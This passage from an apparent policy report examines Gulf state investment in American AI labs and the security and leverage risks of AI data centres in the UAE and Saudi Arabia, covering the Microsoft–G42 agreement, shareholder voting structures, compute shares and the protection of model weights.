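The two companies also signed what they call an Intergovernmental Assurance Agreement. Despite the name it is a contract between Microsoft and G42, although both governments had a say in the negotiations. Chavez describes its main terms:

- Both companies must obey American export law, raise their security standards and keep the technology from reaching anyone it isn't meant for.
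- A joint committee is supposed to meet every quarter to check that they are doing so.
- Microsoft can seek financial penalties through arbitration in London, so it does not have to rely on Emirati courts.

Microsoft and G42 have not published the text of their agreement. Microsoft has said that G42 would screen out Chinese customers, and that Microsoft had considered a "vault within a vault" to isolate the chips and model weights. According to press reports cited by CSIS, G42 may not use Microsoft's services or the chips for surveillance and must ask Microsoft before sharing the technology with other governments or armed forces. In September 2024 the US government approved advanced chips for a site that Microsoft runs in the UAE, with limits on access and use.

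G42 also removed its Huawei equipment. One of its representatives told the CSIS visitors that it had scrapped Chinese hardware worth $1.7 billion to $2 billion, though another admitted that much of it had already lost value. Microsoft officials said their staff had seen Huawei machines being removed. G42 reported selling its stakes in Chinese companies, including ByteDance, the owner of TikTok.

Supporters of more deals can fairly call this a success, but the agreement did not require it. Chavez describes G42's removal of the equipment and sale of the stakes as voluntary decisions, made partly in anticipation of the agreement. G42 says it sold the stakes in November 2023, about five months before Microsoft announced its investment. In December its chief executive, Peng Xiao, told the Financial Times that the company could not work with both sides. G42 wanted American chips and partners, and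 it knew that Washington could refuse. The offer and the threat of refusal probably both mattered, so the case gives some support to people who want more deals and to people who want strict licences, but less to a policy of offering chips without conditions.

G42's separation from China may also be less complete than it looks. Bloomberg reported in July 2024 that G42's Chinese investments had gone to Lunate, another Abu Dhabi fund overseen by Sheikh Tahnoon, G42's chairman. If so, Abu Dhabi kept the holdings that G42 gave up. The agreement also seems to cover only the systems that Microsoft operates, which would leave out much of G42's work with other partners.

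Still, American officials helped get security commitments from a foreign state's leading AI company even though the US government owned no stake in Microsoft. This is the clearest example of a government changing an American company's foreign ties without interfering with the company itself.

### American AI as an export

The Trump administration has made selling AI abroad national policy. In July 2025 the president signed an order to promote exports of the "full stack", meaning chips, data systems, models, security and applications sold as one package. IFP, a think tank that supports the idea, says the aims are to make the United States the world's AI supplier, bring partners into an American-led system and counter China's influence. Under Secretary William Kimmitt argued in the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Department of Commerce Announces New American AI Exports Program Phase* (2026)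 that American leadership in AI depends on exporting the technology to allies.

Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, had made a similar case in January 2025. He thought the first mover would probably win the race with China for international influence, because customers tend to stay with the technology they have built around. The America First Policy Institute's *Exporting American AI to Create Jobs, Grow Our Economy, and Beat China* adds that American standards for using AI will spread along with the products. Even this paper calls for rigorous and consistent security rules to stop chips and cloud computing from reaching adversaries.

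Axios' *Trump's AI exports program moves to the next phase* (2026) described early delays and some confusion in the programme, and the government only began taking proposals in April 2026. In November it chose 33 groups of companies, under a new programme name that replaced "AI" with "SI", for "Super Intelligence". American diplomats will offer foreign buyers a menu of the groups' packages. Stan (2026), in *Salesforce joins the American SI Exports list of 33 consortia*, reports that the chosen packages get faster export reviews and priority consideration for federal financing. IANS's *Indian American-led firms in US AI export push* (2026) notes that the groups get government help with selling but no guaranteed contracts. Nineteen companies, including Microsoft and IBM, lead the groups. Also in November, the UAE, Qatar and Israel agreed to closer AI cooperation with Washington, according to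 Al-Monitor's *Middle East allies sign US AI pact* (2026).

Think tanks that like the goal have doubts about the design. Winter-Levy and Tawil point out that public support is only useful for deals that companies wouldn't make anyway, but those are the deals most likely to fail commercially. They think the government has left the main strategic choices to whichever companies apply. They would support a deal with a serious buyer in a country that could lean towards either Washington or Beijing, provided the buyer would find it hard to switch later. CNAS (2025), another Washington think tank, also wanted to concentrate public money on such "swing markets" where private companies might invest too little. FDD (2025) would prioritise countries that have shown a commitment to American economic security, and names Japan and South Korea as key allies. A programme run on that principle might give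 the Gulf low priority.

### Hedging and vague terms

The UAE has not chosen between the United States and China, and it has good reasons not to. Its non-oil trade with China reached $82 billion in 2023, a third more than in 2021. The Emirati and Chinese air forces trained together in Xinjiang in July 2024, months before Washington named the UAE a major defence partner. An Emirati strategist told the CSIS visitors that a complete break with China was "anathema". The state-owned telecoms company e& works with both Huawei and Microsoft, and in 2021 it took 40 per cent of Khazna, which builds Microsoft's data centres in the UAE. Saudi Arabia has hedged too, investing $400 million in the Chinese AI company Zhipu. Winter-Levy and Tawil think this is a general problem, because the countries where American exports could do most to displace China are also the ones that most want to deal with both.

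The CSIS researchers answer that the United States could reasonably ask the UAE for a firm boundary around AI rather than a complete break with China, since the United States also trades heavily with China while restricting particular technologies. A Microsoft executive told them that the UAE would soon find it too hard to switch back to Huawei. The researchers doubted this because G42 was already buying chips from several makers and designing its software to run on any of them, and Anthropic uses more than one cloud. Emirati officials said they sided with the United States mainly because of its technological lead, which suggests that their loyalty could weaken if the lead shrinks.

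Chavez objects that the terms are vague and differ from deal to deal. Microsoft's agreement with G42 came out of close scrutiny by Congress and several federal agencies. The later Saudi deals had much less oversight, and HUMAIN's Nvidia site, where Americans would have the least control over daily operations, had no published security agreement. Chavez also worries that American companies could become dependent on the Gulf. A company that needs Gulf money might keep quiet about human rights, or a chip maker might fill a Gulf order before one from an American public agency. Gulf investment could even influence Washington's decisions on exports. This objection is Chavez's closest to the argument for state control, but Chavez would still address it with a framework of rules.

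People who favour more deals can reply that rules take time and that Chinese suppliers won't wait for them. Chavez accepts that slow decisions could lose business to Huawei and Alibaba, and credits the exports order with moving towards a more orderly system. But it isn't clear that Gulf buyers would object to a fixed set of rules. Emirati officials complained to the CSIS visitors that American requirements kept changing, and asked for a clear path to better treatment. A G42 executive said the company was losing customers to rivals with looser controls, and wanted the same standards for everyone. On this point the two cases for leaving the labs private differ mostly over how strict the conditions should be.

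### Where the three views part

Much of the dispute between these two views and the case for state control comes down to questions of fact:

- **What do Gulf investors get besides a return?** If they get nothing else, there is little for any government to fix. If they also get a say in the lab's decisions, it matters whether a regulator could remove it.
- **What could a host country take?** State control looks more reasonable if a host could copy the weights or keep the chips useful after a break with Washington, and if no rule about sites could prevent it.
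- **Do conditions hold after a deal is running?** People who want regulation need inspections and licence terms to work for years, at sites that keep growing. The case for state control needs them to fail even when officials try to enforce them.
- **How much can China sell?** If Huawei can supply large sites soon, a refusal from Washington may push the Gulf towards China. If it can't, the United States can afford to be stricter.
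- **Would a government in charge of the labs give up the ties?** The Trump administration's export policy suggests that it would keep at least some of them.

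## What foreign shareholders can and cannot control

The Gulf funds' known stakes in OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceX are small, and at each company someone else holds the deciding votes. A fund's influence over a lab depends mostly on what the lab still hopes to get from it, such as money in the next funding round or a site for a data centre.

### Who holds what

Semafor and Hancock name most of the Gulf investors but rarely say how much each paid or what percentage it received. SoftBank is not a state fund, but its stake in OpenAI is far larger than any known Gulf holding. It said it owned about 11 per cent of OpenAI at the end of 2025.

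| Lab | Investor | When it invested | Sum | Share of the company | Rights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | MGX (Abu Dhabi) | Most recently November 2026 | Not reported | Not reported | OpenAI's foundation picks the directors |
| OpenAI | SoftBank (Japan) | Several rounds, most recently November 2026 | More than $30 billion by the end of 2025 | About 11% at the end of 2025 | As above |
| Anthropic | MGX | February and May 2026 | Not reported | Not reported | One vote a share or none, depending on the class |
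| Anthropic | QIA (Qatar) | By June 2026 | Not reported | Not reported | As above |
| xAI | MGX | Last round before the SpaceX merger | Not reported | Not reported | Minority holder; Musk has the majority of votes |
| xAI | QIA, Oman's state fund and Prince Alwaleed's Kingdom Holding | December 2024 | Not reported | Not reported | As above |
| xAI | HUMAIN (Saudi Arabia) | February 2026 | $3 billion | About 0.24% of SpaceX (estimate) | As above |
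| SpaceX | International Holding Company and Alpha Dhabi (Abu Dhabi) | 2022 | Not reported | Not reported | As above |

An investor in a funding round can't buy more of the company than the whole round sells. Anthropic's $65 billion round in May valued it at $965 billion, so all the investors in that round, including MGX, together received about 6.7 per cent of the company. OpenAI closed the first $11 billion of its latest round in November at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, according to Reuters' *OpenAI gets $11 billion funding at $1.25 trillion valuation, source says* (2026), so MGX, SoftBank and the other investors together received less than 0.9 per cent. MGX will own somewhat more of each lab than it bought in these rounds, because it had invested in both before.

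HUMAIN is the only Gulf investor in the table with both a sum and a percentage. It supplied $3 billion of xAI's $20 billion round just before the merger, and afterwards described itself as a "significant minority shareholder". EnterpriseAM reports that Bloomberg estimated HUMAIN's shares became 0.24 per cent of the merged company. The two descriptions are compatible because HUMAIN supplied 15 per cent of the money in that round, but $3 billion is only about a quarter of one per cent of the merged company's $1.25 trillion value. The merger therefore reduced a Saudi company's share of the votes, although no government had asked for that.

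### Votes and directors at Anthropic

Anthropic has set out its voting rules in detail because it plans to sell shares to the public. It will have five classes of stock under the structure in its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed in October. General votes cover matters that go to stockholders as a whole, including the election of a minority of the directors.

| Class | Who holds it | General votes | Share in profits |
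|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors and others | One per share | Yes |
| N | Mainly strategic business partners | None, unless the law requires it | Yes |
| F | A company formed by the seven founders (a single share) | 50.1% of the total | No |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | None, but it elects the majority of the board | No |
| E | Employees other than the founders | Only on certain limited matters | No |

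The founders hold 50.1 per cent of the votes, which leaves 49.9 per cent for outside shareholders. If a foreign fund held 4 per cent of those outside votes, a figure chosen only for illustration, it would cast about 2 per cent of the total. Even if every other outside shareholder voted with it, they would lose by 49.9 to 50.1.

Class N shares don't vote, so a fund with 4 per cent of the profit-sharing stock may not have 4 per cent of the Class A votes. If a quarter of that stock were Class N and the fund held only Class A, it would have 5.3 per cent of the Class A votes and about 2.7 per cent of the total. If it held only Class N, it would have no general votes. The class of a fund's shares can therefore matter more than the number, although a 4 per cent holding would not give it a majority in either case.

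The board is even harder for an investor to influence. The founders' voting majority lets them choose the directors whom stockholders elect. The trust elects the other directors, who make up most of the board. Anthropic intends the trustees to have no financial interest in the company and to have expertise in AI safety, national security, public policy and social enterprise.

The arrangement depends heavily on the founders. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz concluded from the filing that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust, and that the trust will run the company once enough founders leave (Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*). If the founders' share no longer carried votes at that point, the fund's illustrative 4 per cent would count in full, but the trust would still elect most of the board. Until then, a fund that wants to change what Anthropic does must persuade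 the founders, who also decide whether to take its money.

### Who controls OpenAI and SpaceX

When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, it said that its nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation, would appoint the directors of the new for-profit company and could remove them. The foundation held only about 26 per cent of the shares, so its control came from special rights rather than the size of its stake. SoftBank's 11 per cent stake carried no equivalent power over the board, and MGX would not gain the power to remove directors by doubling or tripling its holding.

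Musk controls SpaceX, and HUMAIN, QIA and MGX could not outvote him even if they acted together. Before the merger, SpaceX told the Federal Communications Commission that he held about 42 per cent of its equity and almost 79 per cent of the votes. The merger has changed the exact figures, but he is still in control.

These structures stop a foreign fund from overruling a lab's leaders, but the leaders can still agree with the fund. In SpaceX's case, no other shareholder could block a Gulf deal that Musk wanted. A small foreign stake is therefore only partly reassuring, and someone worried about foreign ties also needs to know what the leaders want from the fund.

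### Vetoes and information

An investor in a private company often negotiates vetoes over a few decisions, such as issuing new shares that would rank ahead of its own, to protect its money. A foreign investor's veto over where a lab keeps its model weights, or which governments it serves, would be foreign control even if the investor owned only 1 per cent of the company. Whether MGX has any unusual rights depends on its contracts with the labs, which officials should read before they consider the size of its stake.

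Private investors also commonly receive accounts and budgets, and a large one may get a board seat or send an observer to board meetings. None of this involves handing over model weights, but board papers can cover training schedules, chip orders, security failures and plans for new sites, which a foreign government might find useful. A board seat or access to technical information can also bring a small investment before CFIUS.

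MGX is unusual in owning shares in three competitors. If all three sent it detailed reports, it could compare their spending and plans in a way that none of them could. It might also be able to make them compete for its money by offering it to whichever was most accommodating. But a fund that profits from all three has less reason to damage any one of them, and the labs have a commercial reason to keep their secrets from a rival's shareholder.

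A stock market listing would change this balance. Investors' special information rights and vetoes normally end when a company goes public, and the company must then publish the important facts. But it can no longer choose its shareholders. A Gulf fund that Anthropic could refuse in a private round could buy listed shares through a broker without the company's consent. That matters little to a government worried about votes, as long as the founders and the trust keep their voting rights.

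### When the investor is also a business partner

HUMAIN's investment came on top of an agreement with xAI for 500 megawatts of AI infrastructure in Saudi Arabia, half the size of the planned Stargate UAE cluster. HUMAIN calls itself both a "strategic development partner" and an investor. EnterpriseAM suggests that the earlier plans for the site, and for using xAI's Grok chatbot in Saudi Arabia, were an entry point to a wider relationship. If HUMAIN wanted a concession from SpaceX, its role in the infrastructure project would probably give it far more leverage than its 0.24 per cent of the shares. It could delay an expansion or ask for a better price, and Musk's majority of the votes would not prevent either.

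By early November 2026, OpenAI had signed agreements in Abu Dhabi with the government, state investors and energy companies on energy, investment and public services, while funds from the region were reportedly discussing whether to join its financing round (Lee (2026), in *OpenAI expands Abu Dhabi partnerships across energy, government, investment*). Each side could use what it offered in one negotiation as leverage in the other, though the timing doesn't prove that the funding depended on the agreements. OpenAI's share register would show any investment but not the agreements.

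Amazon is American, but its stake in Anthropic suggests that a shareholder can have influence without voting stock. Amazon has invested around $8 billion since 2023, and by April 2026 its stake was worth about $74 billion on paper. Fortune (2026) lists $42.2 billion of this as convertible notes, which are loans that can turn into shares, and $32 billion as nonvoting preferred stock. Amazon also supplies much of Anthropic's computing, which probably adds to its influence.

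Opponents of Gulf money are right that an investor can have leverage without votes. This weakens the case for a popular compromise, letting Gulf funds buy only nonvoting shares, because it would take away a power they barely have. A rule against a lab negotiating for a site in a Gulf country while raising money from that country's government would probably do more, though it would be awkward for companies that raise money almost continuously.

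### How much do the labs need the next round?

Amodei's worry about depending on a fund's next investment is more serious if a lab badly needs the money and cannot get it elsewhere.

Anthropic looks fairly secure financially for now. It had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion, by Mowshowitz's reading of the filing, and it took in $3.9 billion more cash than it spent in the first half of 2026. If its compute bill stayed at $1.25 billion a month, the low end of Semafor's estimate, the cash would cover that bill for nearly nine years even with no revenue.

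Anthropic can turn down any one investor today, but it needs to keep growing to meet its future bills. Mowshowitz puts its compute commitments at roughly $800 billion, six times its cash. *Founder control, Trump risk, giant losses* (Hoffman, Gold and Goswami, 2026) reports $417 billion in future leases for compute and infrastructure. These payments are spread over years, and Anthropic has revenue to put towards them: $16.8 billion in the third quarter of 2026. At that rate, covering $800 billion would take all of its revenue for about twelve years. If growth stopped, a fund with billions to spare would be in a much stronger bargaining position.

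Public markets would give Anthropic another source of money. In November, some investors valued its planned listing at about $1.5 trillion, down from earlier expectations of roughly $2 trillion, according to Reuters. At the lower valuation, selling new shares worth 2 per cent of the company to thousands of buyers would raise $30 billion, as much as the private round that MGX joined in February. A large shareholder could then threaten to sell instead of threatening not to buy. A fund with a 4 per cent holding, worth $60 billion, could push the price down by selling in a hurry, but it would lose a lot of its own money.

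xAI's position depends on SpaceX, which can draw on the parent company's other businesses and on public investors. Hancock reported in June that SpaceX was about to list at a valuation of $1.77 trillion. HUMAIN's $3 billion mattered more to xAI as a separate company raising $20 billion than it does to a company of that size.

OpenAI is more exposed. In September 2026 it planned to raise up to $30 billion at a valuation of up to $1.5 trillion. By early October it was talking to MGX and other Emirati funds about a joint investment of up to $10 billion, according to *传OpenAI洽谈阿联酋资本参与300亿美元融资 多家基金或组建财团注资最高100亿美元* (2026) on the Chinese financial news site 金融界. The round had no lead investor, who would normally propose terms and negotiate the valuation. OpenAI instead offered its shares at a fixed valuation of $1.4 trillion before the new money.

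Later in October, OpenAI cut its target valuation from that price to $1.25 trillion, in a round led by Coatue, an American firm, and investors from the UAE, according to Dina (2026), in *OpenAI funding round valuation cut to $1.25tn as UAE and Coatue lead*. A November brief on another Chinese news site, 钛媒体's *阿联酋投资者集团将成OpenAI新一轮融资最大投资方，软银和Coatue拟各投资数亿美元*, put the Emirati group's commitment in the billions, which would make it the largest investor. The brief said SoftBank and Coatue were each discussing investments in the hundreds of millions. OpenAI then closed the first $11 billion and may raise up to $9 billion more, according to Deutscher (2026), in *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation*.

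The investors willing to pay clearly had some power over the price. It is harder to attribute the lower price to the Emiratis in particular, since enthusiasm for AI companies had declined generally and Anthropic's expected valuation had fallen too. A lower price is also an ordinary commercial concession. It means OpenAI's existing shareholders give up a slightly larger share of the company, and it doesn't give Abu Dhabi a say over models or customers.

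The sums are small next to OpenAI's needs. Even the full $10 billion that the Emirati funds first discussed would be about a twelfth of the $122 billion that OpenAI raised in March, and 1.5 per cent of the more than $665 billion that it has committed to chips and data centres. Losing it would hurt OpenAI, but the company had already accepted a round at least a third smaller than it wanted. Dina's sources called the round an "opportunistic" bridge to a stock market listing. This suggests that OpenAI could have managed without it, though people close to a company that is raising money have good reason to give that impression.

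The better argument for Emirati leverage is that few others were offering as much at the time. OpenAI has also postponed its listing until 2027, reportedly to concentrate on AI safety, so it will rely on private investors for another year, and the Emirati group was the biggest of them in this round. Amodei's concern therefore applies more strongly to OpenAI in late 2026 than to Anthropic, the company he was worried about.

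### Has a Gulf investor changed a lab's decision?

The prospect of Gulf money has changed at least one decision, since Anthropic dropped its own policy in order to seek it. That is different from a shareholder getting a lab to release a model, delay a security measure or build in a particular country. The funding reports list prices and participants, which can't show whether this has happened. An investor would ask privately, and an executive who expected the request might comply before it was made.

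Congress or a regulator could learn more by requiring labs to disclose three things together: the rights each foreign state investor holds, any requests it has made about models or security, and any talks under way with the same government over sites, chips or sales. A regulator could collect this information without owning shares in the labs.

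## What is exposed when AI data centres stand in the UAE and Saudi Arabia

Most of the computing capacity that American labs plan to use in the UAE and Saudi Arabia did not yet exist at the start of December 2026. Stargate UAE was still under construction, many of the Saudi plans run to 2030 or later, and the war with Iran had made Emirati officials rethink where to build.

### What is running and what is planned

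The UAE's biggest project is the 5-gigawatt campus in Abu Dhabi. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025) announced the campus, with a 1-gigawatt first phase and G42 leading a group of American partners.

That first phase is Stargate UAE, which G42 is building for OpenAI and Oracle to operate, according to EconoTimes' *G42 Chief Says UAE Aims to Export AI Services* (2026). Epoch AI is a research group that tracks data centres with satellite images and company disclosures. Its *OpenAI Stargate UAE* lists G42 as the likely owner of the chips and OpenAI as their user. If that is right, a company chaired by the UAE's national security adviser will own the hardware, and American companies will run the software on it.

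The first 200 megawatts are late. They were due in the third quarter of 2026, according to UAE Preferred, a promotional site. In late October G42 still expected them in 2026 but gave no date. On 23 November Epoch listed nothing as running. It projected 200 megawatts for December and the full gigawatt for January 2028, but its newest high-resolution image was a year old by then and showed two partly built halls. A similar building in Ajman, another emirate, is more than a year behind schedule.

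Saudi Arabia has more projects, and most are at an earlier stage. HUMAIN plans 1.9 gigawatts of AI capacity by 2030 and more than 6 by 2034, as Hancock (2026), in *Saudi’s Humain turns to outside investment*, reports. The main sites in both countries are:

| Site | Size | Builder or owner | Main user | State in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stargate UAE | 1 GW | G42 | OpenAI | Under construction, first 200 MW due in December |
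| Rest of the Abu Dhabi campus | 4 GW | Group led by G42 | Mostly unnamed | Planned, design under revision |
| Riyadh and Dammam | 100 MW each | HUMAIN | HUMAIN's customers | Originally due in early 2026 |
| Expansion with Nvidia | Up to 84 MW | HUMAIN | Unnamed American company (50 MW) | First 14 MW due by the end of 2026 |
| East Riyadh campus | 6 GW | HUMAIN | Unnamed | Infrastructure out to tender in May |
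| Al-Saad, Riyadh | 100 MW | HUMAIN | Unnamed | Out to tender in October |
| Oxagon, in Neom | 1.5 GW | HUMAIN and DataVolt | Nebius, a cloud company | Work begun on the first 100 MW, due in 2028 |
| xAI's Saudi site | 500 MW | HUMAIN and xAI | xAI | Announced in November 2025 |

Several trade reports describe the Saudi sites. RCR Wireless' *Humain to launch DCs with US chips in early 2026* covers Riyadh and Dammam, and MEED's *Humain tenders 100MW Riyadh AI data centre* (2026) covers Al-Saad. MEED also covers Oxagon and the east Riyadh campus. Nebius is the first customer for the Neom campus, according to Arab News' *Nebius becomes Humain’s first customer for AI giga campus at Neom* (2026). EconoTimes' *HUMAIN Plans Up to 84 Megawatts of AI Capacity With NVIDIA* (2026) reports that the part of the Nvidia expansion meant for an American company has a target date of June 2027 and still needs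 final agreements.

Bloomberg's *Musk’s xAI to Build 500 Megawatt Data Center in Saudi Arabia* (2025) reported that Elon Musk announced the planned data centre at an investment forum in Washington. At the same time, HUMAIN agreed with Amazon and Nvidia to put 150,000 Nvidia chips in a new "AI Zone" in Riyadh, according to Fortune (2025).

HUMAIN's borrowing gives a better idea of its pace than its announcements do. In November 2026 it signed two loans worth up to $667 million with a Saudi state fund (Arab News' *Humain, Infra sign $667m financing deals to expand Saudi AI infrastructure* (2026)). According to Nexithon Technologies' *Saudi Arabia Finances the Grid Before the GPUs* (2026), one loan pays for chips that would use about 25 megawatts, and the other pays for grid connections big enough for 1 gigawatt. HUMAIN is preparing for a very large build-out, but these loans cover the chips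 for only a small part of it.

### The Gulf's share of American compute

In Aschenbrenner's example, American companies lose a quarter of their compute to Middle Eastern dictatorships. The real share is the capacity they use in the Gulf divided by all the capacity they control, including the Gulf sites. Nobody publishes either number, but it is possible to estimate a rough upper limit for the share.

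Saudi Arabia's data centres of all kinds had a total capacity of 467 megawatts in the first quarter of 2026, according to official data reported by Hancock. *Saudi Arabia’s AI race puts power infrastructure to the test* (Al-Kinani, 2026) gives the same figure for early 2023. The 2026 date looks right, because the consultancy Alvarez & Marsal estimated in August 2026 that Saudi Arabia had 12 watts of data centre capacity per person, or about 420 megawatts for 35 million people. It estimated around 50 watts per person for the UAE, or about 550 megawatts for 11 million people. Together the two countries therefore have about 1 gigawatt, much of it probably used for ordinary computing for banks, websites and government offices.

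AI draws tens of gigawatts worldwide, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. The first two rows below assume that American companies control 20 gigawatts, a low figure that makes the Gulf's share look large.

| Comparison | Gulf | Total with the Gulf | Gulf share |
|---|---|---|---|
| All Saudi and Emirati data centres now, counted as if they were all AI | 1 GW | 20 GW | 5% |
| Stargate UAE's first 200 MW plus HUMAIN's 100 MW sites in Riyadh and Dammam | 0.4 GW | 20 GW | 2% |
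| Stargate UAE and HUMAIN in 2030, against two labs' plans | 2.9 GW | 22 GW | 13% |
| The full Abu Dhabi campus and HUMAIN in 2034, against the world | 11 GW | 100 GW | 11% |
| OpenAI's Stargate sites in 2029 | 1 GW | 10 GW | 10% |
| xAI at the end of 2027 | 0.5 GW | 10 GW | 5% |

The third row compares the Gulf plans with the American plans of OpenAI and xAI alone. *OpenAI Stargate* (Stewart and Cottier, 2026) projects more than 9 gigawatts at Stargate's American sites by 2029, and xAI is aiming for 10 gigawatts by the end of 2027, according to Tom's Hardware's *Elon Musk says xAI will increase data center capacity 7x by 2027*. The total leaves out Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and Anthropic, so the Gulf's true share should be well below 13 per cent. One site in Indiana that Anthropic uses with Amazon already had 1.1 gigawatts in May (Tech Jack Solutions), more than Stargate UAE will have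 when finished.

Fortune reported that HUMAIN hoped to supply 6 per cent of the world's AI computing by 2034. If its planned 6 gigawatts would provide that share, the world total would be 100 gigawatts, and the Abu Dhabi campus would add another 5 per cent. If American companies controlled three quarters of the total, the two countries would host about 15 per cent of American compute. This estimate assumes that the whole Abu Dhabi campus and all of HUMAIN's planned capacity get built.

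These rough estimates are all well below a quarter for American AI as a whole, but a single lab could reach that share. If OpenAI took 3 gigawatts of the Abu Dhabi campus and had 9 in the United States, a quarter of its Stargate capacity would be in the UAE. If it took all 5 gigawatts of the campus, the share would be 36 per cent. Anyone worried about Aschenbrenner's scenario therefore has reason to watch how much of the campus goes to one company.

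Comparing a planned Gulf site with today's American capacity can overstate the Gulf's future share of a company's compute. Tom's Hardware says xAI's target is seven times its present capacity, which puts its present capacity at about 1.4 gigawatts. If a 500-megawatt Saudi site were added today, it would make up 26 per cent of the total, but xAI expects to have several times its present capacity at home by the time it could finish the site.

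Power is also an imperfect measure of compute, because newer chips do more computing per watt. Epoch expects Stargate UAE's first 200 megawatts to provide as much compute as about 253,000 Nvidia H100 chips, and the full gigawatt to provide as much as about 2 million, which is about eight times the compute for five times the power. A Gulf site full of new chips could therefore have a larger share of compute than of power.

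### Theft of model weights

The share of compute located in the two countries has almost no effect on the risk that a model's weights are stolen. A site needs a complete copy of the weights to run the model, so a 14-megawatt site can hold the same weights as a gigawatt one.

A thief who attacks over the internet has to break into the network, find the weights and send them out unnoticed. Physical access makes some of this unnecessary. Someone inside the building can take a drive, attach a device to a server or read data as it moves between chips. The host country's intelligence service could tamper with equipment before the lab's staff switch it on, and it could order local employees to help. An American data centre can have a disloyal employee too, but the US government is unlikely to help that employee steal the weights.

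In May 2025 David Sacks, then the White House adviser on AI, dismissed the worry that the UAE might pass chips to China. The National (2025) quotes him as saying that AI hardware is "not like diamonds smuggled in a briefcase" and that a "trust but verify" agreement would be enough. This is a fair point about racks of servers, which inspectors can count, but it doesn't apply to model weights. A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, fits on a pocket-sized 1-terabyte drive.

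A lab has several ways to protect the weights:

- It can encrypt the stored weights and keep the keys in the United States, so that a stolen drive is useless.
- It can use confidential computing, in which a chip decrypts data only inside a protected area. The chip must first prove to a distant key server that it is running approved software.
- It can limit outgoing traffic from the machines that hold the weights. At 10 megabits a second, 1 terabyte takes more than nine days to leave, which gives the lab time to notice.
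- It can control who enters the halls, film them, and seal the servers so that tampering shows.
- It can keep its best models off the site altogether.

Encryption and traffic limits work well against remote attackers and ordinary thieves. They are weaker against a state that can keep a machine for as long as it likes, because the chip has to decrypt the weights to use them, and a well-equipped laboratory can attack the chip itself. Only the last measure still works if all the others fail, but it makes the site less useful to the AI lab.

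It is much less clear which of these the companies have agreed to. In return for chips, the UAE promised to cut its AI ties with China and to invest in Stargate's American data centres. OpenAI and Oracle will operate Stargate UAE, which should let them choose the software and hold the keys. But Chavez found that in October 2025 the two governments still had not settled the details of their security partnership. Egan, an analyst whom The Cipher Brief interviewed about the Gulf deals, was also concerned that their security measures still had to be worked out.

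The Saudi sites may be more exposed. Blackridge Research's *HUMAIN & xAI Partner to Develop Data Center in Saudi Arabia* reports HUMAIN's statement that xAI's site will be used to train frontier models as well as run them. Training there could expose unreleased models and the methods behind them, which are worth more to a competitor than a model already on sale. HUMAIN also hasn't named the American company that will use 50 megawatts of its Nvidia expansion. If it is a frontier lab, its model weights could end up on machines that HUMAIN owns. American officials should find out which company it is before the chips arrive.

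Theft seems the most serious of the three dangers from a host. It can happen at a small site soon after it opens, without the host breaking openly with Washington, and it is hard to prove afterwards. But the obvious remedy is to keep the most capable models out of buildings that fail a security inspection, and the government could order a private lab to do that. If the government ran the lab itself and kept the site, it would still have to protect the machines there from the same people.

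### Seizing the chips

If the UAE expelled the American operators from Stargate UAE, OpenAI could withdraw the encryption keys, making the weights on the drives unreadable unless somebody had already copied them. Nvidia could also stop sending spare parts and software updates.

The chips would still work, because an ordinary AI chip doesn't need its maker's permission to run and the host would already control the building, power and cooling. Emirati engineers could load an open-weight model, one whose developer has published the weights, or train their own. If G42 owns the chips, as Epoch thinks likely, the government wouldn't need to confiscate them.

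The seized cluster would lose chips slowly, and engineers could take parts from dead servers to keep others running. If 5 per cent of the chips failed each year, a figure chosen only for illustration, about 90 per cent would still work after two years. Falling behind would be a larger problem for the host. On Aschenbrenner's growth figures, the compute used for the largest models rises tenfold in two years, so relative to that compute the cluster would be about a tenth as large as when it was seized.

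A seizure would also cut off the host's supply of new chips. Freifeld reported that G42 no longer needs licences for AI chips under the looser American rules of July 2026. Hancock says that this exemption lasts until 2027 unless G42 changes its structure, and that G42's executives have held early talks about selling a majority stake to American companies. Mohammed Soliman told Hancock that G42 and HUMAIN both wanted outside capital partly to keep their access to American technology. A company seeking American owners to secure its chips is unlikely to want its government to seize an American project.

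These drawbacks would matter less if Aschenbrenner is right that a few months could decide a war. The host's gain would still be limited by how much compute it could seize. If the Gulf held 5 per cent of the compute instead of a quarter, the American lead after a seizure would be nearly three times as long. The Saudi and Emirati governments would also have to act together to seize the full 5 per cent.

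These numbers don't refute Patel's objection that what matters is whether the host has enough compute to automate research at all. If the host had 5 percent of Aschenbrenner's imagined AI researchers, it would still have between 6 and 7 million. But it would also need a model good enough to do the research, so this worry depends heavily on the host having stolen the weights first.

### Threatening to interrupt service

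A host can also pressure a lab by threatening to switch off its site. How much this would hurt depends on the lab's spare capacity. If OpenAI lost 1 gigawatt out of 10, its other sites would have to do about 11 per cent more work to make up for it. With enough spare capacity, it could cope after a few days of disruption. If every site was already full, it would have to limit its customers' use or slow its own research.

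The host would also lose a lot by turning off the power. In the Carnegie study, a 100-megawatt site takes in nearly $200 million a month at its peak, so a gigawatt might take in about $2 billion. Some of that would be G42's money. The Emirati government is also making itself dependent on AI services. It aims to use AI agents in half of its sectors, services and operations within two years, EconoTimes reports. If OpenAI's models do much of that work from Abu Dhabi, turning off the power would disrupt government offices. OpenAI could also threaten to withdraw its service in return.

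A complete shutdown is therefore a poor threat in peacetime. Smaller pressure, such as a partial power cut, is more plausible because the host can apply it without admitting to it. At full size, the campus could use power equal to a quarter of the UAE's current demand (Zanon 2026, *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet*). In a hot summer, officials might have good reasons to cut a data centre's supply before cutting power for air conditioning. If the lab were negotiating with the same government over something else that month, it would have trouble telling whether the cut was caused by a shortage or meant as a warning.

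Saudi Arabia links money to sites more openly. HUMAIN plans a venture fund of at least $10 billion that will invest only in companies that agree to use Saudi data centres or to employ people in the kingdom. "We don't do passive investments," said its chief executive, Tareq Amin. Amodei had hoped to keep Gulf investment in Anthropic purely financial, but a lab could not do that with money from this fund. A regulator would probably find this leverage easier to deal with than a threat over electricity, because the condition is public and the company must accept it before getting the money.

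### What the war with Iran changed

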